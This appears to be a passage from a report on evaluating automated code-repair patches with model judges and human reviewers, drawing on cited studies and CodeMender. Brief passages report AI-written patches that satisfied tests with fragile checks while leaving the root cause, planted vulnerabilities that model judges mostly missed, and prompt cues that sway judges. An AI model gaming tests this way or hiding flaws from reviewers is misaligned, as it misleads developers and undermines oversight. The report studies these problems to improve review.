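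Rejections are easy to follow up because 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews included either an input and its output or a command the model had run and its result. In 18 of the 27 mistaken rejections, the model had found a real defect that the official fix also contains.

### Wrong code that looks right

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested judges that saw the project's name, the issue and the patch but could not run anything. The patches came from 35 configurations of one coding agent, most of which differed in the underlying model. The benchmark's tests determined which patches were wrong.

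| Judge | Wrong patches accepted (median) | Correct patches rejected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |

These wrong patches had failed the benchmark's tests, so a team with such tests would have caught them without a judge. Shen and colleagues used patches that had passed those tests, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much the ability to run code helps.

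Results varied widely around the medians. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of the wrong patches, depending on which configuration had written them. On the same issues, all three judges accepted wrong patches from the more capable half of configurations 21 to 26 percentage points more often than wrong patches from the less capable half. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes look more like a real fix, but Li's data show only a correlation between capability and acceptance of wrong patches.

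A judge's error rate doesn't carry over from one repair model to the next. When Li used a judge's error rates on one version of an agent to correct the judge's scores for the next version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. A team that has measured how often its reviewer is wrong should measure again when it changes the repair model.

A prompt's wording can also influence a judge. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that accuracy rose when a cue in the prompt pointed to the right answer and collapsed when it pointed to the wrong one. The models included Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, both very small. But in a randomised test, Li found no sign that judges accepted more wrong patches when they also saw the coding agent's closing message. It still seems wise to give the reviewer the repair tool's reasons as claims to check, and to leave out any statement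 that the fix is correct.

Deliberate deception is harder to detect. Shen and colleagues report that a model judge was right only 55.4% of the time on average when tested on vulnerabilities that Trad and colleagues had planted in repair patches.

### What helps a model reviewer

Models do far better when given an exact description of what the code should do. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. The models had to give either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation of the problem and a proposed fix.

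| Request | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.8% | 5.9% |

Explanations raised the number of false alarms by about two per hundred correct programs, but they give a developer something to check. When the models correctly rejected a program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, and other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual defect.

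A flagged file in a real project is more like the Django patches, because the code is longer, the requirement is incomplete, and tests have already caught the easy mistakes.

Farrag was repeating an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which had found that older models such as GPT-4o often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt asked for more. Part of the problem was the test material. The original test code never ran the checks for one set of programs, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels, so a reviewer's objection is worth checking even when the tests pass.

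Evidence on the value of running code is mixed. In one experiment Farrag describes, five of six models rejected fewer acceptable patches when given the official test results, and two of them then judged every patch correctly. In another experiment, merely telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

A reviewer that can run code doesn't always do so. At low effort, Opus ran no test in 23 of its 90 Django reviews, so the reviewer's log should record what it ran. Running code also shows only what a program does, not whether that meets the requirement. If a model misunderstands the requirement, the tests it writes will contain the same misunderstanding.

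Google's Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing requirement in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. For each bug, a model drafted a list of requirements from the bug report and the developers' fix. Two developers then checked the draft, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the result to judge patches that had passed the failing test. Three people labelled the same 115 patches and discussed any disagreements. They found 71 invalid and 44 valid. The counts below follow from the published rates:

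| What Gemini received | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements edited by developers | 22 (31%) | 3 (7%) |
| The model's unedited draft | 19 (27%) | 15 (34%) |
| The developers' fix instead of requirements | 29 (41%) | 7 (16%) |

The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements that a correct fix doesn't have to meet. With the edited requirements, Gemini rejected far fewer valid patches, but it didn't catch more invalid ones. The people who labelled the patches also used the edited requirements, which gives the first row an advantage.

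With the edited list, 49 of Gemini's 52 rejections were right, compared with 41 of its 63 approvals. As with CORE, the model's rejections were more reliable than its approvals. A new warning has no developers' fix to draft the requirements from, so someone who knows the code has to supply them.

### How CodeMender checks behaviour

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that repairs security holes. The agent combines a model reviewer with tools that run the code. Its critique tool uses a language model to compare the original and modified code and look for regressions. In one example, the agent changed a function, then called a model judge set up to check that the old and new versions do the same thing (functional equivalence). When the judge finds a difference, the agent revises its work.

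CodeMender can also use comparison runs, fuzzing and SMT solvers. Comparison runs are useful because they can produce an input that proves two versions behave differently, whereas a model judge only estimates whether they do.

A security fix has to change what the program does with an attacker's input, so the judge also needs to know which inputs are attacks and how the program should handle them.

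Google opened a preview of CodeMender to customers in July 2026. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) report in *Now in preview* that the agent first writes an attack and runs it in an isolated environment to confirm that the vulnerability is real. It then writes and tests a patch, and a model judge checks that the patch doesn't disrupt existing functions. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* adds that the agent can start from other scanners' findings, and that a program on the customer's machine compiles the code and runs the tests.

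Developers must approve each patch before it enters the project. Google's researchers likewise reviewed every patch before submitting it to an open-source project, and 72 fixes had been added by October 2025. None of these three accounts includes the model judge's error rate or the number of patches human reviewers rejected, so they don't show how reliable the judge is on its own.

Some evidence suggests that people are still needed at this step. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six complex vulnerabilities under varied conditions. Few patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the application. Some added a fragile check that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place. Six difficult cases can't give a general failure rate, but someone who knows the program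 is well placed to notice mistakes like these. The researchers recommend oversight by engineers with that knowledge.

### What to show a human reviewer

People also disagree about whether a patch is correct. In a preliminary study by Shi and colleagues, three engineers each wrote their own criteria and then judged the same 52 patches. Their agreement was low, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.66 among three new engineers who shared one set of criteria for each bug.

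The shared criteria followed a template, which a team can fill in before it runs the repair tool. For the public field `_number` in the Gerrit library, it might look like this:

| Part of the template | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Any class can change the field directly |
| Requirements | Other classes can no longer do so; the server's `_number` entry still fills the field; callers get the same number as before |
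| Acceptable fixes | A private field with access methods; or `public final`, if no code ever needs to change the value |
| Unacceptable fixes | A renamed field that has lost its link to `_number`; a `NOSONAR` comment |

SonarQube's documentation offers both of the acceptable fixes. Choosing between them requires a search for every use of the field, and the reviewer should see the results of that search. A diff contains only the lines that the tool changed, and a wrong fix may break a line that it left alone. The reviewer should also see

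- the warning, and the tool's reason for treating it as a real defect or a false alarm,
- the full diff, with suppressions, edited tests and new packages listed separately,
- which checks ran, and whether any test runs the edited lines,
- any inputs on which the old and new versions differ, with both results, and
- every concern that a model reviewer raised, even if it approved the fix.

A second candidate fix also helps, if the tool has produced one. When two of CORE's revisions listed different imports, the developers compared them and saw what one or both had left out.

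"Is this fix correct?" is a poor question, because a reviewer can answer yes without checking anything. Questions about particular inputs are harder to wave through. For the wrong fix in Amidst, they could go like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| On which input did the old code give a wrong result? | None found |
| What should `compareNewerIsGreater(1.12, 1.8)` return, and how do you know? | A positive number, because the function's name says that newer versions rank higher |
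| What does the new code return? | −1 |
| Who relies on the old result? | Any code that sorts versions with this function |

The first answer suggests that the warning is a false alarm, and the third shows that the edit breaks the function. A reviewer can find both answers quickly, but only by looking beyond the warning.

If a fix stops an error, the reviewer should also ask what the program does instead. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of crashes in the Linux kernel, describes patches that set a variable to a valid value where the code should have returned an error. These patches prevent the crash, but the program keeps running with a made-up value. The benchmark's model judge matched people's assessments of patches about 90% of the time, so a model can help find such cases.

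Teams should decide in advance how to handle unnecessary changes in a patch. Even with shared criteria, the raters in Google's main study initially disagreed on 34 of the 115 patches. In 15 cases someone had overlooked a requirement, and in 9 they disagreed about changes that went beyond the bug. Shi and colleagues suggest treating any patch with unnecessary changes as invalid. This takes little effort with an automated tool, which can resubmit the fix without those changes.

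A reviewer who doesn't know what the right result is should be free to say so. The fix then waits for someone who does, such as the developer who wrote the code or a team that uses its output.
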